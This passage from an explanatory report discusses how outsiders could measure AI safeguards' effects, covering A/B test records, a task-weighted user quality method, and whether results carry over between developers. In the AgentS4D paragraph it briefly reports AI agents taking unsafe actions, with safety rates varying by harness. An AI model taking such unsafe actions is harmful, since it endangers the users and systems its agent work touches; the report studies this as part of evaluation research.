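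Change.org had also run 27 weeks of A/B tests in which only some users had the tool. Corpus and colleagues had to exclude the 82,781 petitions from that period because they did not know which users had access. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to check its safety claims should therefore record which users had which measures, and give researchers access to that record.

### Differences between users of the same model

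Companies often give a new model to everyone at once, which leaves no group to compare. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes a method for this case at Google. A new version may improve more at some tasks than at others, so users who do different work experience different quality from the same model. The method rates the model on each kind of task and averages the ratings for each user, weighted by what that user did in an earlier period:

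quality for user i = Σ (user i's earlier share of task c) × (the current version's rating on task c).

Suppose the current version scores 4.41 on coding and 3.77 on creative writing. A user who spends 80 percent of their time on coding and the rest on creative writing has a weighted average score of 4.28, and one with the reverse split has 3.90. The method then tests whether the first user is more active than the second, after adjusting for version, subscription type and earlier activity. Fixing the shares of time in advance matters because users may move toward tasks the model has become better at.

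Tribbia tried the method on artificial data for 100,000 users with a known effect of 1.0. The method estimated 0.87, or 1.02 after a correction for errors in the task shares. Ignoring differences between versions gave 0.63. But the correction made the estimates worse for two other outcomes, and the method has not yet been tried on real data. Its main assumption is that coders and writers with the same background would have been equally active if the model had served them equally well. The artificial data satisfied this assumption by design, so the test can't show whether it holds for real users.

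The same idea could work for a safeguard that covers only some topics, by comparing users according to how often they had raised those topics before. This would be much less convincing than random assignment, because people who often ask about pathogens differ from people who ask about recipes in ways that affect misuse directly. The comparison also could not separate the effects of two safeguards that cover the same topics.

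### Whether the result applies at another developer

Even a perfect experiment within one developer estimates only the effects of its own measures on its own model and users. *AgentS4D* (2026) suggests that these effects may differ elsewhere. It tested 20 combinations of language models and harnesses (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and found that safety depends on the combination. Even the safest model took unsafe actions, and its safety rate changed with the harness. A filter that removes eight failures per 1,000 in one product might therefore remove only two in another, where the harness already blocks the other six.

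Effects can also change direction between groups of users. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports simulations with groups of AI agents in 16 languages, in which the direction of safety interventions' effects depended on the language. A developer whose users mostly write in English could therefore publish an average that is correct for its own users but wrong for a competitor with users in other countries. Reporting the results separately by language and type of request would let the competitor reweight them to match its own users, but it would have to repeat the experiment on its own system to account for differences between the models.
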